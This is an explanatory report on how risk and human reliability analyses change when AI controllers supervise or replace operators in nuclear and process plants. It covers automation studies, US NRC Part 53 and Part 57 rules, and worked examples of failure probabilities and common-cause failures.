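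Bainbridge cited comparisons of manual control by experienced and inexperienced process operators. An experienced operator brings the process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. She inferred that an experienced operator who only monitors will come to perform like a beginner. The comparisons show that skill improves control, but they don't measure how fast the skill fades. Fine control also matters little where the operator takes over by pressing a shutdown button.

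Up-to-date knowledge of the process is harder to do without. Bainbridge reported that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who must take over within five minutes has no time for that and will have to make decisions based on very little information.

Her last argument would apply even to a supervisor who never got bored or out of practice. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, the supervisor can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the supervisor also has little basis for disagreeing with it. In 1983, an engineer could at least read the computer's rules afterwards, but a deep neural network has no such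 readable rules.

### What the experiments found

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested part of this argument in the laboratory. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge. Its role ranged from giving no help to making the decisions by itself. When the expert system failed, the participants had to decide alone. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness, meaning they knew less about the state of the task. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. The experiment was too short to test whether skills fade over years, so it supports only the claim about awareness.

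A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 such studies. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, later summarised and defended it. Three of them had worked on the meta-analysis. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when the automation does more of the task or leaves the person less say. For each study in the meta-analysis, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by results, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. A value of +1 means that the measured result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell every time.

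| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The researchers named this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation improves normal operation but makes a breakdown harder to handle. The evidence on breakdowns is modest. Five of the nine studies found worse manual performance with more automation, three found almost no relationship and one found an improvement. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), one of the nine, found no clear effect on manual performance, and situation awareness tended to rise with automation.

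The harm seemed to be greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In studies that compared both kinds of automation, the correlation with manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This is the most important finding for AI systems that make decisions, but it comes from only two experiments.

Most participants in the 18 studies were students, so the results may not carry over to licensed crews. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, re-analysed four older nuclear-simulator studies and mostly did not find the expected losses. In one of the four, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when systems failed. The researchers searched the performance data, videos and interviews and found 17 cases in which operators had probably lost track of the plant, and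 127 in which they seemed to be in the loop. After process experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

Two experiments from 2002 compared different degrees of automation in computerised procedures. In the first, at a French simulator, automation made routine work more efficient but did not measurably affect awareness or the handling of failures. Most participants were engineers working alone rather than licensed operators in crews. In the second, at Halden, professional operators' awareness improved with more automation. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) presented a full-scope simulator study of expert operators as a test of the lumberjack effect and found no support for it.

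Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. A valve in the simulated plant had failed, but the automated procedure system kept working. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked operators which plant parameters were important, but not what the current values were. With eight crews, the experiment might also have missed a real difference. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

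The objection about the valve is convincing. An operator whose aid still works is in a better position than one whose AI system has just made a dangerous mistake, and only the second resembles the rescue that a risk assessment would credit. The objection applies less to the 2009 study, where the automation ran the plant, but that study was exploratory and varied several other things too. So the simulator studies give some hope that professional crews cope better than students, without showing that those crews can rescue a plant from a failing controller.

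Direct evidence on people supervising AI in these industries is scarce. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) screened 481 search results from 2011 to April 2023 for empirical studies in which the intended users worked with an AI system, and only 13 qualified. Researchers in this field most often measured users' perceptions, trust and attitudes, none of which shows how likely a user is to catch a dangerous error.

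There are more studies of driving, but they disagree. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some found drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on. Some found a worse level of mental workload than in manual driving, and others found about the same level. A driver also has seconds to respond, while a control-room crew may have half an hour, so even consistent results would not give an analyst a figure for a nuclear or chemical plant.

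### A rescue in three steps

To rescue a plant from an AI system's mistake, the supervisor has to notice the mistake, understand it and act in time. Suppose, with invented values, that a disengaged supervisor has a 0.5 probability of noticing the mistake, a 0.6 probability of understanding it after noticing it, and a 0.7 probability of acting in time after understanding it. The probability of a rescue is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the rescue fails 79 per cent of the time.

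An analyst who treated the same rescue as an ordinary operator action could arrive at a very different figure. In SPAR-H, the method from the feedwater example, diagnosis and action under nominal conditions have a combined HEP of 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. The disengaged supervisor fails about 72 times as often. Improving only one of the three steps would close little of this gap:

| Case (invented values) | Notices | Understands | Acts in time | Rescue fails |
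| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengaged supervisor | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.79 |
| The same supervisor with a good alarm | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Good alarm and regular practice | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| What an HEP of 0.011 implies | 0.9963 | 0.9963 | 0.9963 | 0.011 |

In the feedwater example, the plant loses both its normal feedwater and the automatic backup about once in a thousand years. If an AI controller must then start the alternative cooling and fails once in a thousand demands, the plant would lose all cooling by this route once in a million years without a supervisor. A risk assessment that assumes an HEP of 0.011 for the supervisor would give a figure of once in about 91 million years. With the disengaged supervisor, the figure is once in about 1.3 million years, which is only slightly better than with no supervisor.

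SPAR-H can produce a figure close to the pessimistic one. If the analyst rated the time as barely adequate, experience as low and stress as high, the multipliers would be 10, 10 and 2, and the diagnosis HEP would be about 0.67 after SPAR-H's correction for several poor ratings. But the supervisor may have a valid licence and twenty years of service, while SPAR-H's benchmark for low experience is less than six months. SPAR-H also allows a low rating for lack of practice, but the analyst has to discover that the supervisor's practice has lapsed, and the training records may not show it.

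The available data make an optimistic estimate of human reliability more likely. The NRC has drawn on experiments with licensed operators at Halden, a database of training scenarios and studies of novices. Crews in experiments and training expect trouble, unlike a supervisor for whom nothing has happened in years. Feary and Roth warn that optimism bias in such estimates is hard to control without representative data from real operations. Skogstad and colleagues also expect analysts to be too optimistic about people who very rarely do anything but must still take control.

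An extra multiplier for the degree of automation would be hard to apply. In the oldest of the four studies that Jamieson and Skraaning re-analysed, experts had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting from records of automatic and manual activity, they found they could justify almost any classification. In a later response to a critic, they doubted that experimental data can predict task performance in any reasonably complex system.

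Tests at the plant could settle the question more easily than most questions about HEPs, because the two estimates are so far apart. If the supervisor fails 79 per cent of the time, the chance of three rescues in a row is below 1 per cent. Three successes in unannounced tests could therefore rule out the pessimistic figure, though confirming an HEP of 0.011 with the usual 95 per cent confidence would take about 270 successes without a failure. The tests would have to come during ordinary shifts, when the supervisor is not expecting them. Frequent tests would keep the supervisor alert and so defeat their purpose, and Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer if someone artificially makes it fail more often.

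### Removing the supervisor or changing the job

One could conclude that a company should remove a supervisor who contributes so little. The risk assessment would no longer count protection that the supervisor doesn't provide, and the designers would have to provide an automatic safeguard instead. The company would also avoid mistaken interventions. Over the German town of Überlingen in 2002, a collision-avoidance system and an air traffic controller gave the crew of a Tupolev airliner contradictory instructions. The crew followed the controller, and their plane collided with a Boeing 757, killing 71 people.

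If the AI controller errs once in a thousand demands and the supervisor rescues 21 per cent of those cases, the supervisor saves the plant in about one demand in 4,800. If the supervisor wrongly overrides the controller more often than that, with equally bad results, the plant is safer without the supervisor. But a disengaged supervisor seldom intervenes, so the false credit is probably the stronger reason for removing the supervisor.

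Removing the operator makes sense only if the AI controller and its automatic safeguards are reliable enough on their own and the plant can reach a safe state without help. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response at any cost. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

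Designers must also foresee the conditions the system will meet. Feary and Roth note that automation has succeeded where the environment is well described and controlled, as with driverless trains. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power, and the prepared procedures no longer applied. Operators connected car batteries to instruments to find out the reactors' condition, which an automatic system would have done only if someone had planned for it.

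The other conclusion is to redesign the work so that the supervisor stays engaged. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) supports this view. It argues that people's ability to vary what they do is an asset, and that few training programmes, procedures or automated systems would work without it. Operators may also want to stay engaged. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

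To stay engaged, a supervisor needs real decisions to make. If the meta-analysis is right about the boundary between analysing information and choosing actions, people should keep choosing at least some of the actions. The company must then accept worse performance in normal operation, where more automation helped most. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody knows about, so operators would also have to practise general problem-solving strategies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training.

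Engineers can help the supervisor by making the automation transparent, so that its responsibilities, goals and activities are directly observable (*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, 2019). They can also use adaptive automation, which changes the degree of automation in response to conditions such as poor performance or high workload. A review for the NRC describes this as a promising remedy for lost awareness, complacency and fading skills. But Bainbridge argued that a person can check a computer's individual decisions only if the computer makes them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. A deep neural network may be unable to meet that condition.

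The choice between the two often depends on the time available. If a failure becomes irreversible within seconds, no redesign will make a human rescue likely, and the calculation should leave out the supervisor. If the failure takes hours to develop and might take an unforeseen form, a practised crew could be valuable. A company may still keep a disengaged supervisor because a regulation requires one, or because someone must take the blame after an accident, but neither reason justifies an HEP of 0.011.

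## Nuclear plants that need no operator action to stay safe

If a company can't count on a supervisor to step in when something goes wrong, designers can try to build a plant that stays safe without intervention. The United States has had a separate legal class for such plants since Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the final rule in the Federal Register. Part 53 is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) licensing framework for new commercial reactors of any type. Under Part 53, a plant that needs no operator action to limit an accident is a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", and any other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility".

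An applicant has to study human error to prove that a plant qualifies as self-reliant, and the plant still has licensed operators afterwards. Self-reliant plants therefore differ from the case that Skogstad and colleagues described, in which no human action is left to assess.

### Four questions about the operator

"The plant doesn't need an operator" can mean that the safety analysis does not rely on human action, that nobody is present, that nobody is allowed to intervene, or that no person is responsible for what happens. A plant can meet the first description without meeting any of the others.

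| Question | Large reactor under the older rules | Self-reliant plant under Part 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the safety analysis credit an operator action? | Usually | No |
| Is an operator present? | Yes, at all times | Depends on the design and the approved staffing plan |
| May an operator intervene? | Yes | Yes, and must be able to shut down the reactor |
| Who is responsible? | The company that holds the licence | The company that holds the licence |

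The AP1000, a Westinghouse design with two reactors running at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, already comes close to needing no operator action to stay safe. After any accident that the NRC requires the design to withstand, gravity and natural circulation can cool the reactor for 72 hours without operator action. The control room still has a full crew because the AP1000 falls under the older staffing rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m). That rule requires at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift at a site with one running reactor, and one of the licensed staff must be at the controls at all times.

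These numbers don't depend on how much the plant needs its crew. According to the law firm K&L Gates in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the approaches the NRC had considered for small or multi-reactor plants under the older rules would require exemptions. Part 53 has no fixed minimum. Instead, the company analyses what its operators have to do, proposes a staffing plan and asks the NRC to approve it.

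In its replies to public comments on Part 53, the NRC (2026) distinguished between whether a plant relies on operators for safety and whether it has them on duty. One commenter wanted to replace the two classes of plant with "continuously staffed" and "not continuously staffed". The NRC refused because a self-reliant plant may or may not have staff on duty around the clock. Another commenter complained that the rule focused too much on operators and ignored the automation of future reactors. The NRC answered that the important question is whether safe operation relies on the operator, regardless of how autonomous the plant is.

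### The five criteria

eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, part of the US government's online code of regulations, lists five criteria. In plainer words:

1. The plant meets Part 53's safety performance criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident.
2. The probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), another systematic risk evaluation, or a combination of them shows that the plant also meets the criteria for all the analysed events without such action.
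3. The designers list the functions that safety requires and assign each to equipment, automation or people. None of these functions relies on a credited human action.
4. The plant's response relies only on safety features that credible human errors cannot disable, and that would not credibly need manual operation after an equipment failure.
5. The plant needs no important human action to achieve adequate defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection in case one fails.

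Most of the criteria on this list require the plant to stay safe in an accident even if the operators do nothing. Criterion 4 adds that people must not be able to make the accident worse, including people who were never in the control room, such as a technician who leaves a valve closed.

An industry commenter proposed softening the requirement so that a plant would qualify if it needs no operator for 72 hours, and argued that few designs could meet a criterion with no time limit. The NRC rejected this because the plant has to reach a defined end state, and going a fixed number of hours without an operator doesn't show that it will. The AP1000's 72 hours would therefore not be enough by themselves.

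The NRC did relax its draft requirements for defence in depth. A commenter had pointed out that they seemed to require every layer of protection to work without people, which would probably be impossible. Under the final rule, operators may provide additional layers as long as the plant has adequate protection without them.

### Human errors that could disable the safety features

At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling started automatically and the operators then cut it back. An analysis of only whether the plant needed an operator to start the cooling would have missed this mistake. Under criterion 4, an applicant must look for such mistakes and show that they cannot defeat the features the plant relies on.

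The rule mentions two ways to do so. One is to use inherent characteristics. In many reactors, for example, the chain reaction slows as the fuel gets hotter, and no operator can switch that effect off. The other is engineered protection against human failure, such as an interlock that blocks a command to close a cooling valve while the reactor is hot. Neither requires AI. Physical features, such as how the fuel behaves and the height of the water tank, can make a plant independent of its operators.

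One commenter asked the NRC to add "digital software/controls" to this part of the rule as another acceptable means. The NRC declined, saying the criterion is meant to ensure very robust protection against human error. Elsewhere in the same document, it wrote that applicants may meet the criteria through automation, inherent characteristics or another method. The two replies are compatible if automation may carry out a safety function but software is not assumed to be robust. An applicant could presumably still argue that a particular digital interlock is an engineered protection.

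Deciding which errors are "credible" is also work for a human reliability analyst, who needs to know which valves technicians close for testing, which displays could mislead an operator and which mistakes one person could repeat on several systems. Error probabilities matter less than usual, because an error that the design makes harmless is harmless however often people commit it. If an error would cause harm, the applicant must either change the design or argue that the error isn't credible, and that argument may include a probability.

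Human reliability analysis (HRA) for a nuclear plant that needs no operator action to stay safe would consist mainly of searching for possible errors, including errors of commission, which are the hardest to list in full.

### Setting every human error probability to 1

To test criterion 2, an analyst can set the human error probability (HEP) of every operator response in the PRA to 1, so that every response fails, and recalculate how often the reactor core would be damaged. If that frequency is still acceptable, the plant doesn't depend on its operators in any of the accidents in the PRA.

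The rule doesn't prescribe this test or name core damage as the measure. "Core damage" has no clear meaning for advanced reactors with liquid fuel, so an analyst would recalculate releases or doses for them instead.

The feedwater example shows how the test works. In that example, the crew must start the alternative cooling after the normal supply and the automatic backup have failed. Suppose that losing all cooling leads to core damage, and that the designers could add a passive cooling system that starts without power or a command and fails once in 10,000 demands.

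| Plant (invented equipment values) | Core damage with a crew HEP of 0.042 | Core damage with a crew HEP of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original plant | Once in 24,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| With passive cooling | Once in 240 million years | Once in 10 million years |
| With passive cooling whose valve technicians leave closed 0.3 per cent of the time | Once in 7.7 million years | Once in 320,000 years |

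The NRC's usual benchmark for core damage in large reactors is once in 10,000 years. The original plant meets this benchmark with its crew, but without them core damage is ten times more frequent than the benchmark allows. The plant with passive cooling meets it easily with or without a crew.

In all three rows, core damage is about 24 times as frequent if the crew always fails. Analysts call this ratio the risk achievement worth of the action and use it to identify the actions that deserve the most attention. Whether a plant is self-reliant depends on how frequent core damage is when the crew always fails, not on the ratio, which is the same for the plant that fails the test and the plant that passes.

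The test has the great advantage of avoiding the weakest numbers in the analysis, the crew's human error probabilities (HEPs) and the dependence between them. With every HEP set to 1, analysts who disagree about those numbers would get the same result.

The test can miss accident sequences if the analyst changes the HEPs only after solving the model. PRA software normally discards combinations of failures whose frequency falls below a cut-off. Suppose an equipment fault occurs once in 100,000 years and leads to core damage only if two independent crew actions also fail, each with an HEP of 0.001. The combined frequency is once in 100 billion years, so the software may drop the combination. Changing the HEPs to 1 afterwards doesn't restore it, although its frequency should now be once in 100,000 years. The analyst has to set the HEPs to 1 and then solve the model again.

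The analyst should keep the probabilities of maintenance errors at their ordinary values. Setting them to 1 as well would mean assuming that technicians leave every valve closed after every test, and hardly any plant would pass. In the last row of the table, a closed valve makes core damage about 31 times as frequent in the plant with passive cooling, even though that plant needs no operator. The frequency is still below the benchmark, but the applicant would have to explain under criterion 4 why this error cannot disable the system, and the simplest answer would be a design without the valve.

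An HEP of 1 also represents a crew that fails to act, but it covers a crew that shuts off the cooling by mistake only if the analyst has included that action in the model.

Finally, no version of the test covers accidents that the analysts didn't think of. One commenter asked the NRC how it would judge whether a plant had enough redundancy and diversity, given that a PRA doesn't include every possible scenario. The NRC replied that it would have to decide this for each application. It also kept a requirement that operators at all plants under Part 53 be able to reach someone with engineering expertise, including a four-year degree. That person, who may be off site, helps with situations that the operators' training and procedures don't cover.

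### What the operators still do

The people who run a self-reliant plant hold a new kind of licence and are called generally licensed reactor operators. The eCFR's *§ 53.810 Generally licensed reactor operators* grants this licence to anyone whose job may involve handling the plant's controls, provided they observe the regulation's restrictions. The NRC doesn't issue individual licences, but it can suspend the licence of anyone who breaks the rules.

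CustomsMobile's *§ 53.805*, a reprint of the regulation on the company's duties, lists what these operators must be qualified to do. They must be able to judge whether equipment is fit for service, control maintenance and changes in the plant's configuration, keep radioactive releases within limits and interpret plant data. They must also be able to evaluate emergency conditions, shut down the reactor, dispatch and direct maintenance staff, carry out their part of the emergency plan and notify the authorities.

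Several of these are human actions that HRA already covers, such as judging whether a pump is fit for service. Under criterion 4, the applicant must have shown that an error in these actions would not disable the features that keep the plant safe.

eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* sets out other duties. Only licensed operators may handle the controls. One of them must directly supervise changes to the reactor core, such as loading fuel, except during refuelling at a plant that can refuel while running. If the company has to break a condition of its licence in an emergency to protect the public, at least one licensed operator must approve this first, so an AI system could recommend the step but not authorise it.

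The rule is much less strict about ordinary changes in power. In load following, an automated system adjusts the plant's output as demand changes. The company must have an operator, an automatic protection system or an automated control system that can refuse a demand that could threaten safe operation. The rule doesn't require an operator to monitor the plant during load following in the way it does for other equipment that can affect the reactor's power. A system could therefore decide to raise or lower the power, or refuse to, without a human taking part in the decision. Part 53 effectively allows human-out-of-the-loop operation for this one task, in both classes of plant.

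Because the plant's response to an accident is not supposed to depend on the operators, the NRC regulates them less closely. They need no medical examination under Part 53, and the NRC doesn't have to approve each of their licensing examinations in advance. In its analysis of the draft rule, the NRC estimated that using these operators would save a plant about two million dollars. It rejected one commenter's suggestion to drop the simulator requirements, and it refused to let the companies approve training programmes.

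### An AI controller on a self-reliant plant

The HEP test alone would not show whether it is safe for an AI system to run such a plant, because a plant can pass the test by relying on the AI system. With the AI controller from the feedwater example, core damage would occur only once in a million years even with every HEP set to 1, so the plant would easily pass as independent of its operators.

The analyst can repeat the test for the controller by setting its failure probability to 1. Without passive cooling, core damage is again expected once in 1,000 years, so the plant depends on the AI system just as the original plant depended on its crew. With passive cooling, the figure is once in 10 million years, and the controller's reliability hardly affects the risk of this accident. The company would then not need to prove that the controller is reliable in emergencies, which would be very hard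 to do for a learned system.

A controller can also do harm by acting. It might stop the wrong pump or raise the power at the wrong moment, and a PRA event called "controller fails to start cooling" would not cover either. For each valve, pump and control rod that the controller can move, the designers would have to assume the worst command at the worst time and check that the passive features still work. Criterion 4 takes the same approach but refers only to human errors. The easiest way to pass this check is to give the controller no connection to the safety features.

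An AI controller at such a plant could still cause expensive damage and long shutdowns, so the company has a strong interest in its quality. But public safety would depend on equipment that works without the controller. Leaving decisions to AI is therefore easiest to justify at plants where neither the AI's decisions nor the operator's matter much in an accident.

The company would also have to repeat the analysis when it changes the plant, because the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires it to ensure that the design continues to meet the five criteria. A software update that gave the controller access to one more valve could undermine the original demonstration, even if the controller had performed perfectly until then.

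### Part 57 and reactors without staff on site

The NRC has since proposed to go further for small reactors. It announced a separate framework, Part 57, on 24 April 2026, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*, and opened it to public comment in May. According to the NRC's online overview, *Proposed Part 57*, applicants could include design features and programmes for off-site or autonomous operation. The staffing and qualification rules would reflect operators' smaller role. Targeted inspections would replace the full-time inspectors the NRC stations at large plants.

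The proposal distinguishes "operator-independent" from "operator-dependent" facilities, much as Part 53 does under longer names. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* describes two entry criteria that a reactor must meet first. An accident must expose a person at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem, roughly the dose an average American gets from natural sources in three years. The reactor must also contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium.

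Part 57 thus limits the harm an accident could do, whereas the five criteria of Part 53 limit the plant's reliance on people. If the worst realistic accident at a reactor licensed under Part 57 exposes a neighbour to 1 rem, the reactor can hardly cause a major accident in the sense used for oil platforms or large nuclear plants. Years of successful autonomous operation at such a reactor would be useful evidence about the technology, but they would not show that AI can safely take over where a failure could kill many people.

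The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research organisation that supports nuclear power, welcomed the proposal but wanted closer scrutiny of these provisions. Its *Part 57* argues that remote and autonomous operation changes how people detect, diagnose and correct problems, and may introduce new kinds of human error while removing others. The institute wants the NRC to explain how a company would show that operator action is unimportant, and how this would remain true over the reactor's life. It also asks what would replace the resident inspectors.

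The institute also questions the NRC's consistency, because the NRC left some of these freedoms out of Part 53 even though a company could apply to license the same small reactor under either framework. It argues that if low consequences justify autonomous operation, the NRC should say so explicitly. The fuel limit is an imperfect measure of those consequences. By the institute's count, NuScale's small reactor would qualify under the limit but GE Vernova's BWRX-300 would not.

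The NRC's *Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking* (2026) summarises a public meeting on 20 May. One participant cited a letter from the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety, which considered the proposal too broad. Another asked whether the rule would keep its cybersecurity protections, which matter for a reactor controlled over a data link. The comment period ended on 15 June.

Part 57 was not yet final in October 2026. That month, the NRC completed a different rule, which lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects. The agency called it "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" since the executive order that also prompted Part 57, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

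### Remote control in a test and AI in working plants

Practice lags behind these rules. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, September 2026) reported that engineers at Purdue University in Indiana had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, for the first time in the United States. The reactor, PUR-1, is a research reactor with digital controls and a thermal power of about 10 kilowatts. A large commercial reactor produces about 300,000 times as much heat and needs cooling long after it shuts down, whereas PUR-1 has almost no heat to remove after shutdown.

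The test shows that a remote system can send power commands to a real reactor and have them carried out, but not that the reactor can operate without a person. The older rules, which also apply to research reactors, require a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running, unless the NRC grants an exemption. Automatic control also isn't necessarily AI, since a few lines of conventional code can raise and lower a reactor's power to follow a target.

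The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that US commercial nuclear plants keep AI away from the controls. Diablo Canyon in California introduced a generative AI tool to help staff search the plant's technical documents. The tool is outside the reactor's decision loop, but it can still affect safety. If it finds an outdated procedure and a technician follows it, the result is a maintenance error. The plant's HRA should therefore account for the tool when estimating how often such errors happen.

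## What takes the operator's place in the risk calculation

Diablo Canyon's search tool can change a human error probability (HEP), whereas an AI system that replaces the operator removes an HEP from the calculation, and the analyst must replace it. Deleting the HEP has the same effect as setting it to 1, which is correct only if nothing takes over the crew's task. If an AI system takes it over, the analyst needs to know how often that system fails on demand and how often the cause of its failure also disables another safety barrier.

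### From an HEP to a probability of failure on demand

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a protective function fails when it is needed. A human error probability (HEP) is the same kind of number for a person, so an analyst can replace an HEP with a PFD without rebuilding the risk model. Chemical companies already use both in layer of protection analysis, a simplified method that multiplies the yearly frequency of a dangerous event by the PFD of each layer of protection against it. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) lists typical values of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm and 0.01 for an automatic control loop. With these values, replacing the operator with an automatic loop would make the accident one-tenth as frequent, provided that the layers fail independently.

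The probability of failure on demand (PFD) has to cover every component involved in detecting a problem and responding to it. If an AI function has a PFD of 0.01, for example, the sensor might contribute 0.001, the model and its computer 0.007, and the valve that carries out the command 0.002. A test of only the model and its computer would miss the sensor and valve failures, which make up 30% of the total.

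A model's accuracy is not a PFD either. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, notes that AI engineers talk of correct answers 94 per cent of the time, whereas failure rates in nuclear process control have to be around one in a million. A model with 94 per cent accuracy would have a PFD of 0.06, worse than the crew's 0.042, if it were wrong as often in emergencies as it is overall. Its PFD is probably higher, because plants produce plenty of data on normal operation and very little on accidents. Demonstrating a low PFD for a learned system is hard, as the next section discusses.

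### Equinor's three roles for AI

Not every AI system at a plant needs its own probability of failure on demand (PFD). In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025) set out a framework for the Norwegian energy company Equinor, where all three work on safety technology. Norwegian law requires oil and gas companies to establish and maintain safety barriers. Equinor divides these into technical elements, such as a shutdown system, and operational elements, which are safety-critical tasks that people perform. An AI application can be a technical element, or it can be a performance shaping factor, which affects how well a technical or operational element performs.

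| Role of the AI application | Example | What the analyst has to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical barrier element | Shuts down equipment in an emergency | Adds a PFD for the AI function |
| Performance shaping factor for a technical element | Monitors the condition of safety equipment | Adjusts the PFD of that equipment |
| Performance shaping factor for an operator's task | Diagnoses the plant's state when alarms flood the control room | Adjusts the operator's HEP |

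The last column is an inference, since the framework contains no calculations. The standby pump described earlier, which technicians test every month, is an example of the second row. If an AI monitor found nine in ten of the pump's hidden faults within a day and technicians repaired them at once, the average chance that a hidden fault has disabled the pump would fall from 0.0004 to about 0.00005. The diagnosis aid in the feedwater example, which nearly halved the crew's HEP, belongs in the third row.

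Only an AI system in the first row has replaced the operator. Ringstad and colleagues list three kinds of pitfall: technical, organisational, and poor interaction between people and the AI. Removing the operator mostly removes the third kind but leaves the other two. A model's performance can decline as conditions at the plant move away from its training data, so a PFD estimate that was correct at commissioning may be too low five years later. The decline will be worse if the company has set aside no staff or money to maintain the model. Ringstad and colleagues therefore want companies to qualify such systems throughout their life cycle.

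They also state that technical barriers should be as independent of each other as practicable. A company can break this rule without noticing by giving one AI system two roles. For example, the system that responds to emergencies might also monitor the automatic trip, the device that shuts the plant down if the response fails. A single software fault could then stop the emergency response and hide that the trip is broken.

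### A more reliable component in a less safe plant

Such a shared failure can have a large effect. In this example, all figures are invented except the operator's HEP of 0.042, which comes from the SPAR-H calculation for the feedwater emergency. A dangerous fault occurs 0.1 times a year, and an operator has to respond. If the operator fails, an independent automatic trip should shut the plant down. The trip fails once in a hundred demands.

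The company replaces the operator with an AI function that has a PFD of 0.01, so it fails less than a quarter as often as the operator did. But the AI function and the trip use the same sensor, which causes one tenth of the AI function's failures. In those cases the trip fails too. In the other nine tenths, the trip still fails one time in a hundred from unrelated causes.

| Who or what responds | Calculation | Accidents per year | Once in |
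| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | 0.1 × 0.042 × 0.01 | 0.000042 | 24,000 years |
| AI, no shared failures | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.000010 | 100,000 years |
| AI, one tenth of failures shared | 0.1 × 0.01 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1) | 0.000109 | 9,200 years |
| The same AI, 30 per cent fewer dangerous faults | 0.07 × 0.01 × (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1) | 0.000076 | 13,100 years |

The AI function is about four times as reliable as the operator, yet accidents become 2.6 times as frequent. The two arrangements are equally safe when the expression in brackets equals the operator's 0.042. If *s* is the shared fraction, then (1 − *s*) × 0.01 + *s* = 0.042, so *s* is about 3.2 per cent. Above that value, replacing the operator with the AI function makes the plant more dangerous.

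Eliminating every failure of the model and its computer would reduce the accident frequency only from 0.000109 to 0.000102, because nearly all the remaining accidents come from the sensor. Adding a separate sensor for the trip would reduce the frequency to 0.00001 without any change to the model.

Risk analysts call this kind of event a common-cause failure and the shared fraction a beta factor. For duplicated hardware they often assume a beta factor between 1 and 10 per cent, a range that includes the break-even value. These values offer little guidance here because an AI controller and a conventional trip are different kinds of equipment. Besides a sensor, the two might share a power supply, a vulnerability to the same cyberattack or a designer's mistaken belief about how the plant behaves. Unlike a shared sensor, a mistaken belief does not appear on a drawing. Bye asks whether AI will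 bring common-cause failures that nobody is thinking about now, and leaves the question open.

The comparison so far is unfair to the AI in one respect, because it assumes that the operator and the trip never fail from the same cause, even though operators read sensors too. If only 1.6 per cent of the operator's failures had a cause that also disabled the trip, the original plant would be as dangerous as the one with the AI. An operator may notice a false reading by checking other gauges or sending someone to look at the tank, but an AI system with access to the same gauges could also compare them. Any claim that the operator fails independently of the trip has to be supported by details of the plant, as does the same claim about the AI.

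Removing the operator also prevents the dangerous faults that operators cause. The last row of the table assumes that 30 per cent of faults began with an operator's mistake and so no longer happen. Accidents are still 1.8 times as frequent as with the operator. Faults would have to fall by 61 per cent, rather than 30, to offset the shared sensor. The 30 per cent reduction raises the break-even value for shared failures from 3.2 to about 5 per cent.

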